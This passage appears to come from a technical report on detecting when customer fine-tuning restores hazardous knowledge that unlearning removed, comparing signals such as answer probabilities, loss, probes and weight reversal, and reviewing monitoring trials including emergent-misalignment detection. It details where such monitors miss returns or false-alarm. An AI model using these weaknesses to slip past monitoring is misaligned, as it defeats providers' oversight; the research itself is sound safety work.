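The probability that the model assigns to the right answer is likely the best signal for routine monitoring, as long as the provider compares it with the same measurement on harmless questions. Graded answers are more useful in the full evaluation after an alarm.

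### Multiple-choice accuracy

Most relearning experiments report accuracy on WMDP or a similar test, so a provider that monitors accuracy can compare its figures with published ones. The sampling noise is easy to calculate. If a model answers a share a of all possible questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n randomly chosen questions is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 30% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. If accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, measured on separate sets of questions, the rise is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference with 100 questions per set and 4.7 with 1,000.

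With a fixed set of questions, only changes in the model add noise, and few studies have measured this noise. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* offers some indirect evidence from eleven cases in which unlearning had barely changed the model. In these cases, about 65 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous documents moved the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores by less than 0.6 points. This small change is reassuring, but these models had retained the hazardous knowledge. A model that assigns nearly equal probability to all four answer options will probably change its answers more often.

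Xiao and colleagues' test was noisier, with only about 29 held-out biology questions, so they averaged each accuracy curve over ten passes through the training data before taking its peak. This works well after a run has finished, but a monitor that averaged its last ten measurements would react late. CUSUM handles noise without such smoothing.

### The probability of the right answer

Accuracy changes only when the model's favourite option changes. Xiao and colleagues instead used expected accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the right option:

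expected accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the probability of the right answer to question i, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. Suppose the right option rises from 20% to 35% while the favourite, a wrong option, falls from 45% to 40%. Accuracy on that question stays at zero, but expected accuracy rises by 15 points. The measure can therefore detect a partial return earlier, and it requires no extra computation, because the evaluation software already calculates these probabilities.

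The probability the model assigns to the correct answer is also less noisy than accuracy. A probability between 0 and 1 can't vary more across questions than a score of exactly 0 or 1 with the same average. If the probabilities average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for 100 questions is 1.0 point, compared with 4.6 points for an accuracy of 30%. The advantage disappears if the model is almost certain of every answer, right or wrong.

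The bet described earlier also works with probabilities. For a limit of 30%, it multiplied the gambler's money by 1 + 0.476(x − 0.30), where x was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If x is instead the probability of the right answer, the average factor is still at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Because x now varies less, the gambler can bet more, replacing 0.476 with 3. If expected accuracy rises to 40%, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.23 per question, ten times as fast as in the worked example. The money would then reach a threshold of 1,000 in about 30 questions instead of about 300. This standard deviation is assumed, so a provider would have to measure it on its own model.

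With so little sampling noise, the main problem becomes harmless changes in the model, such as greater confidence. Suppose the model gives the right option the highest probability on 39% of questions, but its probabilities are nearly even, so expected accuracy is only 27%. Harmless training that makes the model more confident could raise expected accuracy towards 39% without changing its top choice on any question.

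### Loss on hazardous text

Loss on hazardous text measures how badly the model predicts each next token. It has very little noise, since 100 passages of 500 tokens give 50,000 predictions per checkpoint, but it can be almost unrelated to the hazardous knowledge left in an unlearned model.

In one extreme case in TRIAGE, unlearning Qwen3-32B with NPO raised its perplexity on hazardous text by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss had risen by about 92 units per token. Yet the model answered 83.0% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, slightly more than the original model's 81.5%. The unlearning had destroyed its ability to continue hazardous text but left its multiple-choice knowledge intact.

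In such a model, the loss could fall by dozens of units during fine-tuning before the model answered one more question correctly. Some of that fall would probably happen in harmless fine-tuning jobs too, as the model relearned to write fluent technical prose. A provider could remove much of the effect of fluency by comparing the loss on a true statement with the loss on a false version of it, but that is nearly equivalent to measuring the probability of the right answer in a two-option question.

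Loss has a similar weakness in ordinary training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which problems a partly trained model could solve. Predictions from loss averaged 0.58 across six benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.46 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is slightly worse than guessing. These figures concern individual problems, so loss might still track a model's average ability better than they suggest.

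### Graded answers and a cheaper substitute

Free-form answers graded by a language model, as in Hu and colleagues' tests, are the signal most closely related to the hazard, because an attacker needs explanations and plans. A model also can't get 25% of open questions right by guessing, as it can with four-option multiple-choice questions, so a small return of the capability is easier to detect. If the share of good answers rises from 2% to 12%, each answer provides 0.120 units of evidence on average, about five times as much as a multiple-choice answer when accuracy rises from 30% to 40%.

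Grading errors can remove most of that advantage. Suppose the grader passes 5% of bad answers and fails 20% of good ones. The share it passes then rises from 6.5% to 14%, and the evidence per answer falls to 0.036. Harmless fine-tuning can also change the grades. For example, they may fall if a customer trains the model to reply in one sentence. A model that refuses hazardous questions will score badly even when it knows the answers.

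Generating full answers is also slow. Liu and colleagues report that evaluating a seven-billion-parameter model this way took about an hour. They therefore trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether it would solve each problem. This took about three minutes per checkpoint. Their best type of probe averaged 0.79 on the same scale as above, and probes trained on early checkpoints kept working on later ones. The tests covered mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, but no removed capabilities.

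An activation probe could fail to detect the return of an unlearned capability because the information may never have left the activations. After gradient ascent, the accuracy of Das and Roy's linear probes had fallen by only about nine points, whereas the accuracy of the model's own answers had fallen by 26. No published study appears to have measured whether activations change before answers do when a removed capability returns. Even if activations did change first in Das and Roy's model, the change would be small.

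### Changes in the weights

A provider can also skip the questions and inspect the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe a method called WeightWatch that looks for behaviour added by fine-tuning:

1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.
2. In each layer, find the 40 directions in which the difference has the largest effect on the activations.
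3. During normal use, record how strongly each token's activations align with each direction, and keep the lowest and highest values seen.
4. Flag any input that falls outside this range, then widen the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan applied this method to three models that had undergone unlearning or a similar treatment, and tested whether it could detect questions about the supposedly forgotten content. Detection rates ranged from 36.21% to 95.42%, with a median of 91.0%, so the weight difference often contains a trace of what the developer removed. In one of the models, removing some of these directions from the activations restored part of the hazardous knowledge.

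However, WeightWatch monitors inputs while people use a finished model and doesn't test training checkpoints. Its guarantee against false alarms also applies to inputs. If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest sets a new high or low along a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so a 1% bound requires 256,000 harmless inputs, although the false alarm rates measured in practice were low.

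For checkpoints, a provider could calculate how much of the unlearning a customer's job has undone. If θ₀ is the original model, θ_U the unlearned model and θ_t the current checkpoint, the reversal score is

r_t = (θ_t − θ_U) · (θ₀ − θ_U) / ‖θ₀ − θ_U‖².

It starts at 0 and reaches 1 when training has moved the weights all the way back along the line to the original model. Random drift would barely affect it, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

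*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes small networks that computed logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause, then fine-tuned the networks on unrelated clauses. In every scenario, the fraction of the weight change that ran parallel to the erasure was close to 1. Unrelated training tended to undo the erasure rather than move the weights randomly, which supports the idea behind the reversal score. But if language models behave the same way, harmless fine-tuning jobs will often raise the score, and the provider won't know how large a rise it takes to restore hazardous knowledge. The score also can't be calculated for filtered models, which have no earlier weights to return to. Nobody appears to have tried it as an alarm, and trials of other internal signals, such as rank statistics and trait directions, have looked for different changes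 during training.

### Gradient agreement

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the customer's batch. Call that gradient g_c and the learning rate η. Let L_h be the loss on a set of hazardous questions with their correct answers, and g_h its gradient. A step against g_h would help restore the removed knowledge, so the provider can check whether the customer's steps point the same way. To first order, the hazardous loss after one step is

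L_h(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_h(θ) − η g_h · g_c.

The customer's step lowers the hazardous loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. For example, in a model with two weights, the gradients g_h = (3, 1) and g_c = (2, −4) have a dot product of 6 − 4 = 2, so the step lowers the hazardous loss slightly even though the gradients have opposite signs for the second weight.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses this expansion to estimate how an unlearning step affects other data. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses it to explain why training on data the model should keep can also lower its loss on data it should forget. Both apply the expansion to unlearning itself, but no published study appears to have tested gradient agreement as an alarm during later fine-tuning.

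There is a simple reason to doubt that it would give much extra warning. Adding up the first-order changes over many steps gives approximately

L_h(θ_T) − L_h(θ₀),

where θ₀ now stands for the weights at the start of the job. The provider can measure this difference directly, at about a third of the compute needed for g_h. A running total of gradient agreement is therefore an expensive approximation to the hazardous loss, with the same weaknesses. Its real advantage is that the provider can calculate it *before* applying a step, and separately for each training example. It could then skip a suspicious batch or trace a return to particular examples. Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, so the provider would have to use the actual weight change in place of ηg_c.

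Harmless and hazardous data can also have very similar gradients. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared the gradients of examples to forget and examples to keep in two image classifiers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction, was 0.990 in one and 0.999 in the other. Similarity was lower in networks that had trained long enough to "grok", or generalise well long after fitting their training data. In the first two classifiers, nearly every harmless batch would set off an alarm based on gradient agreement. Language models may separate topics better, but a provider would have to check this.

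Even an accurate prediction for one step may be a poor guide to a whole run. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested whether synthetic examples could restore a class that image classifiers had been made to forget. In theory, the alignment between synthetic and real examples largely determines the expected effect of a single step. But one unlearning method had low final recovery despite comparatively strong alignment for some classes, while another had more recovery with alignment near zero.

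The theory is also incomplete for hazardous knowledge. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests how training on related text could restore forgotten knowledge even if the text doesn't contain it. The text's gradients may be linked more strongly to answers that express the knowledge than to answers that don't. However, this explanation covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, and models learn most hazardous biology in pretraining.

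Other gradient-based measures may be too slow for frequent use. TRIAGE measures how sensitive each weight is to hazardous text and how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Across eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, larger changes in sensitivity correlated with greater recovery after relearning (rank correlation 0.65). This could help a provider decide which models need close monitoring. But a full evaluation took two to three hours for the smaller models, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the unlearning run.

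### A matched control set

All of these signals can change for reasons other than the return of the specific capability that was removed. For example, relearning partly repaired the Zephyr-7B model that gradient ascent had badly damaged.

A control set of harmless questions in the same format can help separate a targeted return from general repair. Let r be the rise in the hazardous score caused by the returning capability, and s the rise from everything else, such as general repair or practice with the format. Then, apart from noise,

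- change in the hazardous score = r + s
- change in the control score = λr + κs
- difference between the changes = (1 − λ)r + (1 − κ)s.

A well-matched control set has κ close to 1 and λ close to 0, so subtracting its score from the hazardous score cancels general repair but preserves the signal of a real return. The provider can then run CUSUM or an e-detector on the difference. In the damaged Zephyr model, accuracy rose by 16.5 points on hazardous questions and by 28.2 points, from 0.263 to 0.545, on general ones. The difference of −11.7 points would not trigger an alarm.

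TRIAGE's results for Llama-3.1-8B show a problem with using closely related questions, such as harmless biology, as a control for hazardous biology. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after relearning. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Removal method and subject | Hazardous questions | General questions | Related harmless questions | Difference from general | Difference from related |
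|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | +36.5 | −0.1 | +17.5 | +36.6 | +19.0 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | +18.2 | −0.1 | +25.0 | +18.3 | −6.8 |
| Adaptive-RMU, biology | +41.8 | +3.2 | +30.0 | +38.6 | +11.8 |
| Adaptive-RMU, cybersecurity | +18.6 | +3.2 | +45.0 | +15.4 | −26.4 |

All four returns are visible when general questions are the control, but both cybersecurity returns would go unnoticed with related questions. Unlearning had also removed harmless security knowledge, which came back at the same time. In the notation above, λ was greater than 1.

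The related sets were small, apparently about 40 biology questions and 20 security questions, so these figures are rough. Larger sets, scored before relearning, measure the damage more precisely. RMU scored only about 4 points below a nearly unchanged model on 310 related biology questions, but 24 points below it on 100 security questions. Related biology questions may therefore be a usable control for this model, but the security questions are not.

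Using general questions as the control can instead cause false alarms. If a customer fine-tunes on harmless cell biology, the hazardous score may rise while the general score stays flat. The provider could add a second control of related questions that both the original and the unlearned model answer wrongly. Undoing the unlearning should not raise that score much, but training on new biology might. Some of these answers would become right by chance, so the provider would need to measure the normal rise on harmless runs.

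A control set also adds noise. If the provider asks 100 hazardous and 100 control questions, and the model answers both sets with similar accuracy and independent errors, the difference between the two scores has twice the variance of the hazardous score alone. The first-order delay in the worked example then grows from about three checkpoints to about six. Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores, and repeating the same questions, should reverse much of that increase.

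The difference fails more seriously when the model starts out badly damaged. Before unlearning, Zephyr averaged about 54.6% on the hazardous questions and 60.4% on the general ones. A complete return to those levels would have raised the hazardous score by 30 points and the general score by 34, for a difference of −4, so the test would have missed it. Even the partial repair brought the hazardous score to about 41%, which is a concern whatever the cause. A provider should therefore also set a fixed limit on the hazardous score. Few providers would offer customers a model as damaged as this one, but milder damage could hide a smaller return in the same way.

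A stricter comparison would use a second model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of systems that store facts as links between entities, applied the same fine-tuning to an unlearned model and one retrained without the forgotten facts. Any extra recovery in the unlearned model must then come from what unlearning left behind. Yoon and colleagues also define the ideal result using a retrained model, in which harmless fine-tuning should not bring forgotten content back. Retraining a large language model would be far too expensive, and running every fine-tuning job twice would double its cost. A provider with a small filtered model could still use it during calibration to learn which harmless datasets raise scores on hazardous questions even in a model that never had the knowledge.

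## Trials of alarms on real training runs

Nobody appears to have tried an alarm on a returning hazardous capability, but four trials on other changes during training are similar enough to the monitoring loop to show what tends to go wrong. The changes were general damage to a language model, broad misalignment, a newly learned ability to copy repeated text, and a loss of information in an image model.

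### CUSUM on a language model in training

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, came closest to the proposal by running CUSUM tests while fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. The tests were meant to detect general damage to the model, which Wang defined as a rise in its loss on 256 held-out texts.

The tests monitored five statistics that describe how widely the model's activations on those texts spread over different directions. One of them, the effective rank, is

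exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. If k directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is k, and if one direction has nearly all of it, the value is close to 1. Engineers often read a falling rank as a sign of damage.

To score a change detector, one needs runs with a known change point. Wang created them by forking. For each of three random seeds, the model trained normally for 300 steps, and Wang then continued from that checkpoint in four separate branches of 600 steps:

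- ordinary training, as before
- training at 15 times the normal learning rate
- training on the same eight examples over and over
- training on school mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate.

Branches from the same seed share their history up to the fork, so any later difference comes from the new training conditions. Wang measured each branch every 10 steps. He set the baseline, noise level and threshold for each statistic using the healthy branches of two seeds, then tested the alarm on the branches of the third, repeating this so that each seed served once as the test seed. Each statistic had one CUSUM for rises and one for falls, and the alarm sounded when any of the ten CUSUMs crossed its threshold.

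The table compares this alarm with a much simpler one, which sounds when the loss on the held-out texts is more than three standard deviations above its healthy average. Times are in steps after the fork.

| Branch | Ten CUSUMs | Simple loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10–20 | 10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| Switch to mathematics | 20–60 | 10 |
| Healthy (false alarms) | 60, 450 and 460 | none |

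The CUSUMs detected the damage in all nine damaged runs, but they were faster than the loss limit in only one, by a single checkpoint, and slower in six. They also gave a false alarm on every unseen healthy run. The loss had an unfair advantage, because Wang used it to define damage. But a provider watching for the return of a removed capability could have the same advantage by measuring the model's answers to hazardous questions directly. This is a reason to prefer such measurements to general statistics of the activations.

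The alarm needed to test for both rises and falls in rank. When the model trained on eight repeated examples, its activations spread out more, so their rank rose as the model's loss got worse. A CUSUM that tested only for a falling rank never sounded on these runs. A provider monitoring activations for a returning capability might also not know whether to test for a rise or a fall, whereas accuracy on hazardous questions should rise.

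Wang's thresholds were high, at 12 to 20 standard deviations, but there were still false alarms. The healthy runs differed from one another by more than each varied over time. One rank statistic was 814.2 for one seed and 812.9 and 813.1 for the other two, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The highest seed was therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above the other two at every checkpoint. Wang's CUSUMs subtract half a standard deviation at each checkpoint, so this offset would add about 1.9 each time and pass a threshold of 12 at the seventh checkpoint. The actual false alarm came at the sixth.

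Measuring each run relative to its own value at the fork removes the offset. When Wang tried this after seeing the results, one of the three healthy runs no longer set off an alarm, but the other two still did, after 140 and 240 steps.

### Why two healthy runs cannot certify a 0.5% error rate

Wang wanted at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per run. Any of the ten CUSUMs could raise one, so each could have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. With two calibration runs, the observed rate for a CUSUM can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so meeting the target requires a threshold that neither run crosses.

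Zero false alarms in two runs is very weak evidence that a test rarely gives them. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 50% would produce that result a quarter of the time, and one with a rate of 78% would still produce it one time in twenty. Ruling out rates above 0.5% with 95% confidence takes 598 healthy runs without a false alarm. These runs must be separate from the ones used to set the threshold, because one can always find a threshold that two particular runs don't cross.

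Suppose each statistic's threshold is just above its highest value in two calibration runs. A third healthy run then has a one in three chance of exceeding a given threshold. With 12 independent statistics, the chance that it exceeds at least one threshold is 1 − (2/3)¹², or about 99%. Wang simulated a similar case with 12 independent statistics and found a false-alarm rate of 98.5%.

A provider could use fewer healthy runs by combining the ten sums into one test. The whole-run comparison described earlier guarantees a false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1) with n healthy runs, so testing the ten sums separately at 0.5% each would take 199 runs. The provider could instead put the sums on a common scale, fixed in advance, and record only the largest value in each run. A single test of that value at 5% would take 19 runs.

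More runs would have been practical at this scale. A 600-step branch took Wang 9 to 13 minutes on one graphics card, so 598 of them would take roughly 90 to 130 hours, not counting the shared first 300 steps. For a hosted model a thousand times larger, a provider would probably have to rely on past customer jobs instead of new runs.

### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from the model's activations, without generating any answers.

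The researchers chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they instructed the original model to show the trait in some prompts and its opposite in others, and took the average difference in activations as the trait's direction. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model being trained and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction since training began. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converted the seven distances into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The alarm sounded if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

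Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate random forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning runs on four datasets. They tested the alarm on three other datasets, with 36 runs and 468 checkpoints in total. The measured rate of misaligned answers exceeded 6% at 217 of these checkpoints. The alarm missed four of the 217 (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). All five false positives occurred in runs that later became misaligned, so they could also count as early warnings.

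A further experiment shows that the monitor responded more strongly to harmful fine-tuning than to harmless fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on the same prompts about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with safety-conscious ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the safety-conscious answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment rose only 21% as high. Across the four models, the alarm missed 6.2% of misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the rest. A provider monitoring for hazardous biology could run a similar test by training on harmless and hazardous answers to the same biology prompts.

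Among the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the measured rate passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead time was zero. These timings are imprecise because each checkpoint's rate was measured from at most 72 answers, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points at a true rate of 6%. Some of the apparent early and late alarms may reflect this noise.

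### What CUSUM could add to these scores

Nghiem and colleagues judged each checkpoint separately, so a CUSUM on their predictions might detect a slow rise sooner. Suppose the prediction averages 2% in harmless runs, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the provider designs a CUSUM to detect a rise to 4%, with the usual threshold of ln 1000. If the prediction rises by half a point per checkpoint, the CUSUM raises an alarm when it reaches 5%. The fixed 6% limit raises an alarm three checkpoints (30 training steps) later.

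But the same CUSUM would stop some harmless jobs. After the safety-conscious sports training, the predicted rate for Mistral 7B was 4.25%, although none of the graded answers was misaligned. If the predicted rate stayed at that level for three checkpoints, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm, but the fixed limit would not. Most of the error in these predictions is probably systematic, because a given checkpoint always produces nearly the same activations on the same prompts. The CUSUM would add up this error across checkpoints, as in Wang's healthy runs.

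A CUSUM can also count the same evidence repeatedly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that when models lost their safety training during harmless fine-tuning, their weights had drifted steadily in certain "danger directions". A CUSUM that added up the distance from the starting point would count early drift again at every checkpoint, because that distance already includes all the earlier drift.

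A better input would be the change in distance since the last checkpoint, minus the change expected in harmless training. The sum would then rise only when the model drifted faster than normal. Nghiem and colleagues' tests on longer runs suggest that the rate of drift is useful. An alarm based on distance alone wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints in harmless runs of 626 steps. When they also gave the classifier the step number and the average drift per step, and calibrated it on a long harmless run, it caught every misaligned checkpoint in the harmful long runs and wrongly flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless checkpoints for any model.

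In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a much simpler monitor. They fine-tuned models on medicine, law and code in turn, and after each subject measured what share of 200 harmful requests the model refused. If the refusal rate was more than 5% below its original level, they trained the model for another 200 steps to restore its safety behaviour. Comparing with the original model is sensible because it counts small losses that add up over several subjects. But they measured only once per subject, after three passes through 5,000 examples, so a removed capability that returned within 25 steps would have been present for nearly all of that training. The 5% limit is also close to the sampling noise. At a refusal rate of 90%, it is a drop of 4.5 percentage points, about twice the standard error for 200 randomly chosen prompts.

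### Forecasting a capability from its precursor

The trial with the longest lead time monitored a precursor to the capability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction heads, the parts of a language model that let it continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Anna Karenina", an induction head helps the model predict "Karenina" after the next "Anna". Induction heads build on a simpler part, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and usually forms first.

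Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random seeds. The ability to copy repeated text appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm on the previous-token head went off a median of 975 steps earlier (range 825 to 1,125), or about 15% of the run. An alarm on the training loss, for which Howe chose the best threshold in hindsight, predicted the order in which the models would acquire the ability equally well, but its lead was only 50 steps.

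To measure false alarms, Howe built runs in which the capability could not form, because a model that hasn't learned to copy by the end of an ordinary run might have done so later. Ten runs used the same artificial language without any repetition, so copying was never useful, and five used models with a single layer, which cannot form induction heads. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

Howe then designed a harder test, using a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Because previous-token heads were now useful without copying, they formed even in the 10 runs where copying could not develop, and the alarm went off falsely in all of them. The revised alarm also required a second sign at the same checkpoint, the first slight improvement in the model's actual copying. It gave no false alarms in those 10 runs, and its median lead in runs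 where copying did develop was 1,900 steps.

The blocked run is the most useful thing to borrow when testing alarms for a removed capability. Fine-tuning a small filtered model on typical customer data would provide one. The data should include material likely to cause false alarms, such as the false biology documents that raised WMDP scores in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. An alarm that also requires better free-form answers might not go off at that rise, just as Howe's combined alarm did not go off when previous-token heads formed without copying.

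The long lead time is less likely to carry over. No one has identified a precursor for the return of hazardous biology, and an unlearned model may not need to build a new circuit, since most of the knowledge seems to be already present. The timescales also differ greatly. In Howe's runs, the previous-token alarm came about 84% of the way to the step where the capability appeared. If the same fraction held for a capability that returned in 25 steps, the alarm would come four steps ahead, which is less than the interval between checkpoints in any of these trials.

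### A decline that most signals missed

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested standard alarms on a change that was easy to verify. Kakati trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on simulated images of particle showers. Three known factors determined each image, two for its shape and one for its energy, so Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how well a simple regression recovered these factors from the encoder's output.

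In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this measure rose and then fell abruptly, without returning to its peak. The training loss improved throughout, as did most of the 11 signals that engineers might monitor without knowing the factors. Eight of them were better in runs with the decline than in runs without it.

Kakati applied CUSUM, an exponentially weighted moving average and the Page–Hinkley test to many versions of these signals, with two ways of setting the thresholds. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the start of the decline, where an epoch is a block of 500 training steps. The best of more than 150 combinations, picked with hindsight, gave timely alarms for only 9 of 26 declines. Three signals reached that number, but they also gave false alarms in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs without a decline.

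One signal, which Kakati found through a coding mistake, did far better. It was a version of LiDAR, a form of effective rank that compares groups of related images. The images in a group should have had the same shape and energy, but Kakati's code kept only the energy fixed and drew a new shape for each image. Differences between groups then mostly reflected energy, one of the factors the encoder was losing. With this version, CUSUM and the moving average caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and gave at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. They caught at most one decline when the shapes matched and the thresholds were set the same way.

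This result is the clearest evidence in these trials that the choice of signal matters more than the choice of test. Kakati points out that the better signal could not serve as a practical monitor because it requires knowing the factors behind the images. But a provider monitoring for the return of a removed capability knows what the developer removed and can write questions about it. General signals such as rank or training loss do not use that knowledge.

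### Too few healthy runs

The trials used hundreds or thousands of checkpoints but very few independent healthy runs. Because checkpoints within a run resemble one another, each run counts as roughly one observation when estimating how many harmless jobs a provider's monitor would stop. The table gives the false alarms in runs where the change never occurred, with a 95% confidence interval for each true rate.

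| Alarm | Healthy or blocked runs | Runs with a false alarm | Consistent true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, ten CUSUMs | 3 | 3 | 29–100% |
| Nghiem and colleagues, trait monitor | 12 | 0 | 0–26% |
| Howe, previous-token head alone, harder language | 10 | 10 | 69–100% |
| Howe, combined alarm, harder language | 10 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Kakati, LiDAR with new shapes | 13 | at most 1 | 0–36% |

Even with no false alarms in 12 healthy runs, the monitor could still stop a quarter of harmless jobs. The ranges also understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the runs were independent samples of the jobs the monitor would check. Nghiem and colleagues used the same dataset for all 12 of their healthy runs, and Wang used each of three healthy runs to help calibrate the monitor for the others.

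Howe argues that leading AI companies have a worse version of the same problem, because they train each large model once and have no matching run in which a capability could not form. This is true of the original training, but a provider of hosted fine-tuning may have thousands of past jobs on the same base model. That is a much better starting point than any of these researchers had, though each job used for calibration would need a full evaluation.

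### Detecting a change is not the same as warning of it

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks that researchers often score together: classifying a finished output, detecting a failure already under way, and warning before it begins. The alarms monitored models for one failure, getting stuck in a repetitive loop while writing text. One rule flagged any answer that reached the maximum length. It scored almost perfectly as a classifier, because answers with loops always ran to the limit, but it could never warn of a loop before it began.

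De Negri and colleagues also ranked 27 versions of an activation probe and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by early warnings on new data. When they ranked the probes by early warnings from the start, the correlation was 0.94. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of 0.989 but a median lead time of zero. A provider should therefore choose its monitor by lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate.

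An alarm that gives no lead over a strict limit can still come well before serious damage. In Wang's mathematics branches, the loss passed the sensitive three-standard-deviation limit after 10 steps, before any of the CUSUM alarms. But it didn't reach Wang's threshold for more serious damage, 0.30 above the loss of the healthy branch, until 190 to 220 steps after the fork. The CUSUM alarms came at least 130 steps before that, and the simple loss limit gave even earlier warning. A monitor for a removed capability could gain lead time in the same way if it detected the first reliable rise well below the level the provider considers unacceptable. This works only if the capability returns gradually. After gradient ascent, Das and Roy's model regained half of its lost accuracy in ten steps, which leaves little time between the first reliable rise and an unacceptable level.

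After training, CUSUM can also help date a change, but the dates can be unreliable. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used a retrospective version to estimate when a language model began to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They compared the average signal before and after each possible change point and chose the point with the largest difference. For nine kinds of grammar that the model learned late, the average estimate was step 20,367, while another standard method gave step 6,994. A provider trying to trace a returned capability to a particular batch of data would need more precise dates.

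### Alarms that stop working when training changes

An alarm calibrated for one kind of training can fail without warning on another. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random-forest alarm on their four smaller models and applied it to a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where it missed every misaligned checkpoint. After they refitted it on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4%. The alarm fitted on the smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which is about the same size as the Qwen model, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

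The fine-tuning method also affects how well an alarm works. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their alarm on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, the alarm missed 21.7% of misaligned checkpoints, although its scores still separated most misaligned checkpoints from the others. Activations stopped drifting after about 10 steps with full fine-tuning and about 60 with LoRA. Lowering the alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but they needed the results of the full fine-tuning runs to know how far to lower it.

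The alarm did worse when training started from a model that was already misaligned. The original alarm never sounded, and recalibrating it did not restore a similar balance between misses and false alarms. Similarly, if a model had already regained part of a removed capability in an earlier fine-tuning job, a monitor that took that model's score as its new baseline could overlook the regained part.

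Howe found that timing also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the previous-token alarm and the appearance of copying, so a forecast of 975 steps after the alarm no longer worked. A proportional forecast, that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, was correct in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. For a returning capability, a provider could similarly space its checkpoints by the amount of training done, taking the learning rate into account, rather than by a fixed number of steps.

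In another set of experiments, on small networks that generalise long after fitting their training data, Howe found that reducing false alarms can make a monitor more fragile. A forecaster that used several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms on ordinary runs. It succeeded partly by tracking the overall size of the weights. When Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer indicated progress, the forecaster lost its lead. A simpler probe still worked, but it was more prone to false alarms in networks that only appeared to be making progress.

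*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats the monitoring of language models as a change-detection problem, says that a provider may need to suspend old guarantees after such a break and recalibrate. The provider would notice if the old alarm became too sensitive, because false alarms would start to interrupt customers' jobs. But if the alarm stopped detecting the capability, the provider would see only silence, as it would during a long series of harmless jobs. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to deliberately restore the capability in a private copy of the new model and check that the alarm sounds in time.

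## Tests of finished fine-tuned models and what providers do

A provider can also test the finished model after training ends. The test can still be sequential, but each observation is an answer to a test question instead of a checkpoint. The model no longer changes, so the test doesn't have to find a change point or allow for drift. If the result is unclear, the provider can ask more questions.

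### Comparing the new model with the old one

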